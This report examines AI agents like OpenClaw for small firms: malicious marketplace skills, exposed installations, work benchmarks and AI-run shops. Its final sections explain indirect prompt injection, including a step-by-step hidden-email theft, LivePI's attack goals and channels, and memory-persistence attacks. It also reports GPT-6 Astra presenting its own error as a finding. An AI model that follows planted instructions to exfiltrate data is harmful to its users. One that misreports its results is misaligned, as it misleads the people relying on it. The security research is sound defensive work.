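| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 with a critical issue | 76 |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 620 | 400 |

The share of confirmed cases on ClawHub in February was 1.9 percent, about 12 times the share on the two marketplaces that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied. Part of the difference may come from a few very active attackers. Snyk's researchers counted copies separately and found that one party had used a program to create more than 40 similar skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute over half of their 157 cases to a single attacker who imitated well-known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) covers 703 malicious skills gathered from ClawHub and attributes most of them to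 a few large campaigns. One person with a script can therefore quickly double a marketplace's percentage without making its popular skills more dangerous.

A malicious skill usually does what its description promises but also does something harmful. One calculator skill did arithmetic but also gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A "seamless cloud backup" skill with 2,847 downloads collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an address that looked like a backup service's. Agents make theft easier to hide because a skill can present it as part of the job. For example, if a skill is supposed to send invoices, a request for the user's email password looks like normal set-up.

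Snyk found both harmful code and prompt injection in 91 percent of the malicious skills it confirmed. The injected instructions prepare the agent to accept something a person would probably refuse, such as installing a program from an unknown website, and the code then carries out the theft.

Some developers accidentally expose their own passwords in the skills they publish. Snyk's researchers found passwords or access keys written into 34 ClawHub skills, though attackers had planted some of these for their own purposes. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the passwords and keys they found in a larger collection of 238,180 skills, and 12 still worked. Most of those 12 gave access to paid AI services, so a stranger could have run up a bill for the owner. A small firm that publishes a skill could make the same mistake, but these leaks don't directly endanger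 people who install the skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues found a danger in marketplaces that only link to skills stored on GitHub. When the author of a skill changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put something else at the same address. They found 121 skills that an attacker could have taken over this way, including one with 2,032 downloads. The marketplace listing would not have changed. ClawHub is less exposed because it stores its own copies.

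### How marketplace screening changed in 2026

At the beginning of the year, the two marketplaces in the Liu studies didn't require a security review. Marketplaces relied on outsiders to report bad skills. The maintainers removed all 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, but eight of the 76 that Snyk identified were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published its findings on February 5.

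By March ClawHub was running two automatic scanners, and other marketplaces had their own. The scanners flagged so many skills that the results were hard to use. ClawHub's reports marked 46.8 percent of its skills as suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33.

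The false alarms arise because legitimate skills also need powerful tools. A skill that checks a calendar has to read a password and send it to the calendar service, which looks much like theft to a simple scanner. The skill library *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that scanners regularly make this mistake with skills that read their own access key and contact their own service.

Holzbauer and colleagues tried to filter out false alarms by checking whether each flagged skill fitted the software project around it. Of the 2,887 skills they rechecked, only 15 (0.52 percent) still came from a suspicious project, which suggests that most alarms on those marketplaces were false. But the check only works for skills with a GitHub project, so it left out ClawHub entirely, and an attacker can build a respectable-looking project around a bad skill.

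The most detailed test of ClawHub's own screening came in September, in *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The registry had grown from 33,399 skills on March 20 to 65,175 on June 22, and three scanners now covered nearly all of them: one based on a language model, one that looks for patterns in the code, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. Of the 61,990 skills with a result from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, and all three flagged 446. The flagged skills were still listed in the registry.

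Almost none of the flags meant that a scanner had identified an attack. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and exactly one "malicious".

Two people with security experience examined 180 skills, without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which scanner was right. They asked whether each skill gave a definite reason for a person to review it, a broader question than whether it was malicious, and settled on 69 that did.

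| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it caught | Share of its flags that people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Code patterns | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

People also had concerns about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply only to the 276 skills from which Xiong and Zhang drew their sample. They used only skills that hadn't changed since March, to be sure that the people and the scanners had seen the same files. Newer skills may be easier or harder to judge.

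Feedback from other users offers little help in choosing a skill. In June, 78 percent of the skills on ClawHub had no stars and no comments. Snyk's researchers warn that download counts can also mislead, because attackers can inflate them.

Malicious skills still reached registries that claimed to screen for them. Of the 400 in the MalSkills study, 262 came from three such registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, which found at least 82 that concealed a harmful purpose. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more on ClawHub, including two that installed password-stealing software on Macs.

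Outsiders also became less able to check ClawHub's skills. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments.

### How many installations strangers can reach

OpenClaw has a control page, a web page where the owner gives the agent instructions and connects its accounts. Security companies look for these pages by sending requests to addresses across the internet and checking the replies. They usually call an installation "exposed" if its page responds, even if a stranger can't log in.

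Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early count from January 31, when most of the pages it found still required an access token, a kind of password. A few days later, Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted every installation that the security company Bitsight had seen over 13 days, including those that had since gone offline. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, produced the largest of the February counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the company's initial total, and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports the total that made headlines soon afterwards.

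| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Installations | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with OpenClaw's earlier names in the title |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight (Cruz) | More than 30,000 | All those seen on any day, on the usual port |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses |
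| February 12 | SecurityScorecard (Constantinescu) | More than 135,000 | Installations facing the internet |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | 63,070 | Installations that answered a scan that day |

The February jump is too fast for new users alone to explain. Constantinescu notes that other reports on the same day still gave lower counts, so SecurityScorecard's scan had probably just reached more of the internet. For the same reason, the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 may not be real. CyberDesserts considers the two methods comparable and credits the fall to owners who secured their machines, but the numbers come from different companies, and Censys' own count nearly tripled between January and March.

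Second-hand figures differ even more. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a claim that 500,000 installations were reachable in late March, eight times the number CyberDesserts found in the same period.

By October the number of OpenClaw control pages on the internet seems to have levelled off. ClawBeat's summary of Sabin (2026), *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, puts it at just over 54,000, somewhat fewer than in March. Sabin reported that Censys had found 63 percent more AI-related systems on the internet than nine months before, but that figure covers 44 different products.

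How easily a stranger could get into one of these installations depends on how the owner set it up. Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, writes that by default OpenClaw accepts connections from anywhere, while Censys writes that it accepts them only from the machine it runs on. Cruz explains that the set-up program asks the owner to choose, and that people who want to reach their agent from elsewhere open the control page to the network and get an error message, because OpenClaw doesn't trust the connection. Some then turn off the check. Others install a second program that forwards outside requests, which then seem to OpenClaw to come from its own machine. This can leave the page with no password.

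Even when OpenClaw insisted on a password, it accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

Attackers can also get in through known bugs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63 percent of the installations SecurityScorecard found were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4 percent. The company may have updated its number, or the two figures may cover different bugs. By either figure, thousands of owners hadn't installed a recent version.

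Few of these machines are likely to belong to small Western media or venture firms. Three Chinese cloud companies hosted about half of those in the March count. A Mac mini in an office normally sits behind a router and wouldn't appear in any of the counts, though its agent can still read a hostile email. The scans matter most for a firm that rents a server, as LAUNCH did. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes.

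### Thefts from real users

None of these works traces a theft from a named user to an agent or a skill. SecurityScorecard's account is mostly about what attackers could do, and the company's vice president for threat intelligence says it is "pretty safe to say" that somebody will try to hijack the machines. Infosecurity Magazine writes that this is already happening, citing the 549 installations that SecurityScorecard linked with earlier breaches. But those breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw.

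The closest thing to a documented case is a criminal's advertisement for access to a chief executive's computer, described in a VentureBeat report carried by Claw Times. The seller said that the executive was using OpenClaw at the time, and that the agent kept its notes in ordinary text files that any buyer could read. The report's source, the security company Cato Networks, was relaying the seller's claim. If the claim is true, the agent made the break-in more valuable, but it may not have been how the intruder got in.

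Still, some users probably lost something. The malicious backup skill had thousands of downloads, and it would have worked on anyone who installed it and ran a backup. A victim might never connect a stolen password with a skill they had installed weeks earlier.

How often this happens to small firms is unknown, and none of these researchers surveyed them. Bitsight sorted the installations it found by industry, and technology was the most common. But that category includes companies that rent out servers, so a two-person podcast company using a rented server would probably count as technology too.

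## How well agents do research and office work when tested

The people who reported savings at LAUNCH and SaaStr had set up the agents themselves, and nobody else graded the agents' work. Better evidence comes from tests in which people compare an agent's output with what they would accept from a professional. The test closest to a small firm's work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Its staff gather facts, make charts and write short reports, as people at a business newsletter or a venture firm do.

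### Epoch's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch published a first round of results from testing six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

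Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric listing the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The top scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) cautions against taking this to mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have earned the easier points. Epoch would have rejected the same work from a person or sent it back for changes.

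On November 17 Epoch published results that included newer versions of both models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, evidently a lower standard, at analysing a data centre.

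The 17-point gap between the leaders is surprising because they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A firm using the index to choose between the two models would have had little reason to prefer either.

The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, only tasks that they fail will remain. Epoch was also grading software that might take over its employees' jobs, which could have made it strict, although it now partly automates its chart-making.

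In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A producer who received a briefing with a mistake like this would see a confidently stated conclusion and no sign of the error.

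The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters to any firm that hopes to save time by having one agent check another.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests that idea on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including advertising videos, floor plans, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected the projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

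When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successors will probably do better.

Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own output. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on every project, each success would have cost about $950 in model fees, more than the average freelancer's price. The true cost was lower because many projects finished under the limit, but someone would still have had to find the 38 good results among the 240.

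The Center tried using an automated judge for that job. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for some older models matched the human one, then tested it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, but it ranked the models in roughly the right order. An agent that reviews drafts can therefore help a firm decide which of two is better, but its finding that a draft is good enough is much less reliable.

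One of GPT-5.5's failures shows what the judge could miss. The client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model would have seen this, but the judge couldn't reliably operate the design software.

Poor quality was the most common failure in the first round. It accounted for 45.6 percent of failures, and incomplete or malformed work for another 35.7 percent, according to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article. The agents' success rate didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a firm can't assume that a twenty-minute job is safer to hand over than a day's work.

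### Office tasks

The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design and video work, which a podcast company may need but a venture firm mostly doesn't. Two other tests are closer to office work. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives agents Google's office software and tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours. Agents' Last Exam covers 122 jobs from 55 industries, and graders can verify all the results.

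| Test | Best result | Model | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own tasks (Hong) | 82% of rubric points; no task passed | Fable 5.2 | November |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | 15.8% of projects | Fable 5 | July |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*) | 75.5% | Sonnet 5.5 | September |
| Agents' Last Exam (Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*) | 45.9% of tasks passed | Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn |

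In the last row, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of the tasks but scored 77.4 percent. An agent can evidently do most of a job correctly and still fail it, as happened at Epoch. This difference explains much of the disagreement between these tests, and it allows promoters and sceptics of agents to support their views with figures from the same leaderboard.

Mercor recruits experts who help AI companies train and test models, and Snorkel AI sells data for the same purpose, so both benefit from interest in their benchmarks. A more basic limit is that the benchmarks give agents tasks that someone has already defined. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three such tests in February, including APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well defined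 and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

### Why briefings and memos are harder

Models have an advantage on tasks where software can check the answer, because developers can train them on thousands of similar problems and reward the attempts that succeed. An agent can also test its work as it goes, since a broken formula makes a spreadsheet show an error. It gets no such error message when a briefing leaves out the most important fact about a guest.

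An agent writing an investment memo can add up a start-up's sales, compare the total with the pitch deck and list its competitors. Each of those steps has a right answer. In a hypothetical memo, one customer provides 70 percent of the revenue and its contract ends in March. The agent may report both facts correctly on page four, after a long description of the market. A partner would want them in the first paragraph, because they could determine whether the firm invests at all. The spreadsheet contains no rule for this, and the right placement may differ for a fund that already knows the customer well.

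A guest briefing depends even more on things outside the documents, such as what the host asked last time or what listeners are tired of hearing. Jason Calacanis had doubts about his agent's provocative questions, and no program could have determined whether they were good.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from tax work. A woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, when she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and she waited another year for a buyer, that omission would have cost her a lot of money. Surge AI earns its money from testing and training models,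 so it had a reason to choose a memorable failure, but an accountant would still recognise the omission as serious.

A test of AI on academic research found a similar split. In November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Political science is very different from booking podcast guests, but a producer also has to choose a question before anyone can research it.

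These results come from recent models, and some of the gaps may close soon. Fable's average in Epoch's tests rose from 65 to 82 percent between two reports published less than a month apart, though the tasks may not have been identical. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a busy editor to spot.

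### A café under an agent's management

In a longer trial, an agent has to decide for itself what needs doing. In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Andon Labs gave Mona a budget of $21,000 and told it to run the café at a profit, be friendly and work out the details. Mona orders supplies, hires the people who make the coffee and messages them on Slack.

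The administrative work went well. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. These jobs resemble what small firms ask of their agents, and it is clear when each is finished.

Mona ordered supplies poorly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and it sometimes ordered too much bread or ordered it too late. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

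Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying that the agent forgets an order once it drops out of the window. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) presents this as her speculation. It would explain the glove purchases better than the egg purchases, because an agent that remembered every past order could still buy eggs without checking how anyone would cook them.

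The café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month, about $200 a day. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, so its income had fallen unless customers had started spending more than $20 each. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days the agent's model fees matched or exceeded the café's income. Many new cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon has no human-run café to compare this one with, so the loss is weaker evidence about the agent than the gloves and the eggs are.

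Andon's shop in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, has had similar trouble. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a September visit that found no customers and nothing useful for sale. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, said that Luna could do each task individually but that "a strategic element" might be missing. Andon builds these shops to study such failures and gets a good deal of publicity from them.

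Both agents run on newer models than the Claude model that managed a small shop in an earlier trial by Anthropic and Andon. That model lost money after employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

### Net time saved

An operator needs to weigh the time an agent saves on a task against the time someone spends checking the work and the errors that get through or take a long time to repair. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any firm.

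Suppose an agent saves 90 minutes on each guest briefing, and checking each one takes 30 minutes. One briefing in ten has an error that takes three hours to fix, perhaps because the producer has to apologise to the guest and re-record a segment. Over ten briefings, the agent saves 15 hours, but checking takes five and the error takes three. That leaves a net saving of seven hours, or 42 minutes per briefing, though the operator would probably report the saving as 90 minutes.

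| Briefings with a costly error | Expected saving per briefing |
|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes |
| One in 20 | 51 minutes |
| One in ten | 42 minutes |
| One in five | 24 minutes |
| One in three | Nothing |
| One in two | A loss of 30 minutes |

The saving disappears at an error rate of one in three because the agent saves an hour per task after checking, and each error loses three hours. Checking time matters as much as the error rate. If it doubled to an hour, the saving would disappear at one error in six. SaaStr found that checking eventually took longer than building, and a firm in that position could lose time even with a fairly accurate agent.

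With the same error rate, skipping the check would save 90 minutes minus a tenth of the time lost to an uncaught error. If an uncaught error wastes eight hours, the saving is again 42 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than eight hours, as a false revenue figure in an investment memo easily could. It probably isn't worthwhile for a list of articles that a producer will read anyway.

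None of the operators has published the numbers needed for this calculation. For example, LAUNCH forecast that it would save ten hours a week on booking guests, but it did not give an error rate or a separate figure for time spent checking.

### What the tests leave out

Work that fails a test can still be useful. If every briefing fell below a firm's standard but an editor could fix each one in 20 minutes after the half-hour check, the agent in the example would still save 40 minutes per briefing. Epoch asked whether it could hand a task over completely, but many small firms only want a rough draft, or a first pass through 200 pitches that a person will read later.

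The tests also give agents less preparation than a determined operator would. Epoch's models had a new employee's background information and one attempt, while staff at LAUNCH and SaaStr corrected their agents for weeks or months. These corrections should help with preferences that someone can write down, such as never inviting two competitors to the same episode. They are less likely to help with the customer whose contract ends in March, because nobody had written a rule about that customer before reading the memo.

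Access to a firm's own records could make a larger difference. AgFunder's agent can search ten years of calls and deal memos, and a partner's past decisions give some evidence of what that partner considers important. The standard benchmarks give every agent the same files, so they have no equivalent to these records. To find out whether agents can learn a firm's judgment from its archive, USV or AgFunder could have partners grade memos without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them.

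Tests leave out some conditions that make agents perform worse at work. A test with a fixed set of files can't reproduce a failure like the one at SaaStr, where the agenda was correct until the conference passed 50 sessions. The café and the shop come closer to real work because Andon left the agents running for months, and their old decisions kept causing new problems.

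## Experiments on hidden instructions in emails, pages and files

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent later reads. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent, unlike the employees who got cheap tungsten cubes from Anthropic's shop agent. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested indirect injection on working installations of OpenClaw.

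The attack is possible because the operator's rules and a stranger's email reach the model in one sequence of tokens. Special markers divide the sequence into sections, such as user messages and tool results, and developers train models to give some sections more authority than others. This training makes a model less likely to follow an order from the wrong section but can't rule this out, because every part of the sequence can affect what the model produces next.

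Website developers once had a similar problem, because text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command in the site's database. They solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for text that it should not treat as instructions.

Agent frameworks try to guard against hidden instructions by labelling outside material. OpenClaw puts a warning around such material, but McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that it did so only for certain sources. They also got past the warning with text that imitated OpenClaw's formatting.

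A rule to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either. A podcast guest who asks for a later recording date is giving an instruction that a booking agent should act on. The agent shouldn't comply if the same guest asks for the private phone numbers of all the other guests. The two requests may be worded similarly, but a guest is entitled to make only the first.

### One email, step by step

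In a hypothetical case, the venture firm's agent that reads new pitches at eight each morning has a login that covers the whole mailbox. One of the emails introduces a plausible start-up. Further down, a paragraph in type too pale for a person to notice describes forwarding the firm's recent correspondence to an outside address as a routine part of handling applications.

The framework fetches the email and adds its text to the sequence, including the pale paragraph, because the model receives the characters but not their colour. Usually the model does not follow the paragraph's instructions and requests a web search for the company's name. When the attack works, the model requests a search of the mailbox instead. The framework checks only that the request has the right form, then returns the firm's recent messages. The sequence now contains the private messages and the outside address. On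 the next pass, the model requests an email to that address containing the messages, and the framework sends it.

The agent then goes back to the pitches, adds the start-up to the spreadsheet and posts its usual summary, so the partners see nothing unusual. The stolen messages may still be in the sent folder, but someone would have to check there to find them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model gives a similar example and points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. He can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

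### A live test with five models

Most earlier tests of hidden instructions used imitation websites and email systems. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead tested a real installation of OpenClaw on a rented server. They connected it to a live browser and to working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and gave it a folder of made-up private files and a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Solana.

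The attacks had five goals:

- send an outsider a summary of recent private emails
- search the files for wallet passwords and email them away
- turn off the server's firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run a stranger's program
- transfer cryptocurrency to the attacker

The instructions arrived through seven channels: group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, an email, a to-do file on the server, a tutorial page on GitHub, and links to public code. For the email, the file and the tutorial, the researchers used ten kinds of disguise, such as placing the harmful step at the end of an ordinary checklist or inventing a record of earlier approvals. They combined each disguise with each of five goals, which made 50 cases per channel. The chats added 15 cases and the code links four, for a total of 169.

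An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails, wallet transactions and changed security settings.

| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50) | To-do file (50) | Code links (4) | Tutorial page (50) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
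| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

In the group-chat attacks, a group member openly told the agent what to do. The agent complied every time, with every model, even though the member's account had no permission to message it privately. Zhao and colleagues traced the fault to OpenClaw, which put messages from anyone in the group into the section of the model's input reserved for the user, while emails and web pages went into the section for tool results. The model therefore received group members' orders in the same form as its owner's.

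This may be the study's most practical finding for a small firm. A venture firm that put such an agent in a Slack channel with the founders it backs would have given each founder most of the owner's power over the agent. The result applies to OpenClaw as it was that spring, and its developers may have changed the labelling since.

The totals in the last column depend heavily on how many cases each channel had. Of the 18 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats and two through code links. Only one of the 150 attacks through other channels succeeded, compared with 31 of the same 150 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A firm whose agent reads email but isn't in any group chats would therefore learn more from the email column, where the choice of model changed the rate tenfold.

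The models differed even more on attacks in the to-do file. Half of these worked on GLM-5, compared with 6 percent of the email attacks. Perhaps a list of orders looks more natural in a to-do file, but the researchers didn't test the same text in a file with another name. They also didn't report repeated runs, so the zeros are less reassuring than they look. With a true success rate of 6 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that 50 tries would all fail.

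A simulated test would probably have missed the fault in the group chats, which was in the real connection between OpenClaw and the chat services. Researchers who build an imitation chat service decide how its messages reach the model, and they would normally label a stranger's message as outside material. A live account also shows whether an email actually left the mailbox, while a simulation may record only that the agent tried to send one.

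### Attacks on cheaper models

Three months earlier, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, had tested OpenClaw with stand-in services they controlled. They chose 131 skills that an attacker could use to do damage, including ones that send email, pay invoices and reset passwords. Each run began with a harmless request. The researchers hid an instruction in the result of the agent's first tool call and checked whether the agent then used the skill the attacker wanted.

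Without added defences, it did so in 34 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model and the disguise. These rates are far above most of LivePI's email results, but the models were much weaker. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and a small version of Qwen2.5, all released in 2024. They also counted the call to the skill as a success, which is easier to achieve than getting money out of a wallet.

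The figures are still relevant to firms that try to save money. Lukas Durand at LAUNCH planned to send simple tasks to cheaper models, and a first pass through the inbox is an obvious candidate. The model least able to resist an attack would then be reading mail from strangers. A cheap model could sort a firm's mail fairly safely, but only if it had no tools that an attacker would want to use.

In the same runs, the agents called a tool at least 95 percent of the time. The attacks mostly changed which tool an agent used and rarely stopped it from working, so an owner who checks only that the agent is active wouldn't notice them.

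### Instructions that wait in memory

In the pitch-email example, the theft happens within a few minutes of the agent reading the message. A memory file allows a longer delay. An agent might read a web page on Monday and save a planted instruction in its notes. On Thursday, a new session loads the notes, and the agent reads the instruction alongside the firm's own rules, with no sign that it came from a web page.

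An instruction saved in an agent's memory may take effect during a later job that is more valuable to the attacker. The agent might use only public websites on Monday, then need the investor database on Thursday. A firm might think its private data was safe because no job that used it also handled untrusted material, but it could still lose the data if the jobs shared a memory. Deleting the original page or email wouldn't help, because the agent has its own copy of the instruction. This also makes the cause hard to trace.

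McCauley and colleagues demonstrated a version of this on February 3, 2026, by asking an OpenClaw agent to summarise a web page on which they had hidden instructions. The agent downloaded and ran the researchers' program, which added a few lines to a file that OpenClaw reads every 30 minutes. At each of these checks, the agent then contacted the researchers' server to fetch new tasks and carry them out. In one task, it sent them the owner's stored passwords for other services. OpenClaw also loaded the file at the start of each conversation, so starting a new chat didn't end the attack. OpenClaw never prompted the owner to approve any of these actions.

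The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems and benefits when customers worry about agents. They attacked their own installation and didn't report how often the attack failed. The experiment shows that the sequence of steps was possible on OpenClaw in its first months, but it is weak evidence of how likely the attack is to work on a current version.

Wang and colleagues found that, with no added defences, their agents changed an entry in long-term memory at an attacker's request in 60 to 72 percent of cases and revealed one in 54 to 63 percent. Short-term memory was somewhat harder to read or alter. In the tests of changing memory, though, the attacker gave the agent orders directly, as a member of a group chat could. Someone who could only email the agent would presumably succeed less often.

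*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) extends the idea to everything an agent stores, including its skills. Its researchers ran 12 attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw agent with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A planted skill can be worse than a planted note because it may contain code as well as advice. Strangers already publish malicious skills on ClawHub, but in this kind of attack the agent acquires one without its owner installing anything.

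An agent may fail to act on a planted instruction in its memory, just as it may with a legitimate one. OpenClaw may cut a long memory file short, and SaaStr's agent used a banned email address although the ban was in its memory. But an attacker needs the instruction to work only once, and an agent that runs a check every half hour provides many chances.

### Rates that developers publish

Anthropic reports results from a test run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and applied them to 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to steal data, destroy it, take over a system or move money. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

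| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among models from other companies, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without the filters that Anthropic uses in many of its products to look for injected instructions. The models' general safety filters were on, and they switched 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded at about the same low rate on both models, in one of the 1,653 runs handled by Opus 4.8 and four of the 5,471 handled by Fable 5.1.

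Fable 5.1's average covers settings with different rates. After 15 attempts, the rate was 0.0 percent when the agent worked through tools, but 4.1 percent when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Jason Calacanis recommended running an agent through an ordinary browser window to get around websites' blocks, which would move it from the setting with the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

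The comparison with other companies' models is less certain, because those models may have had different safeguards switched on. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. In a separate test of agents that use web browsers, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 also worked on newer Claude models that lacked extra safeguards.

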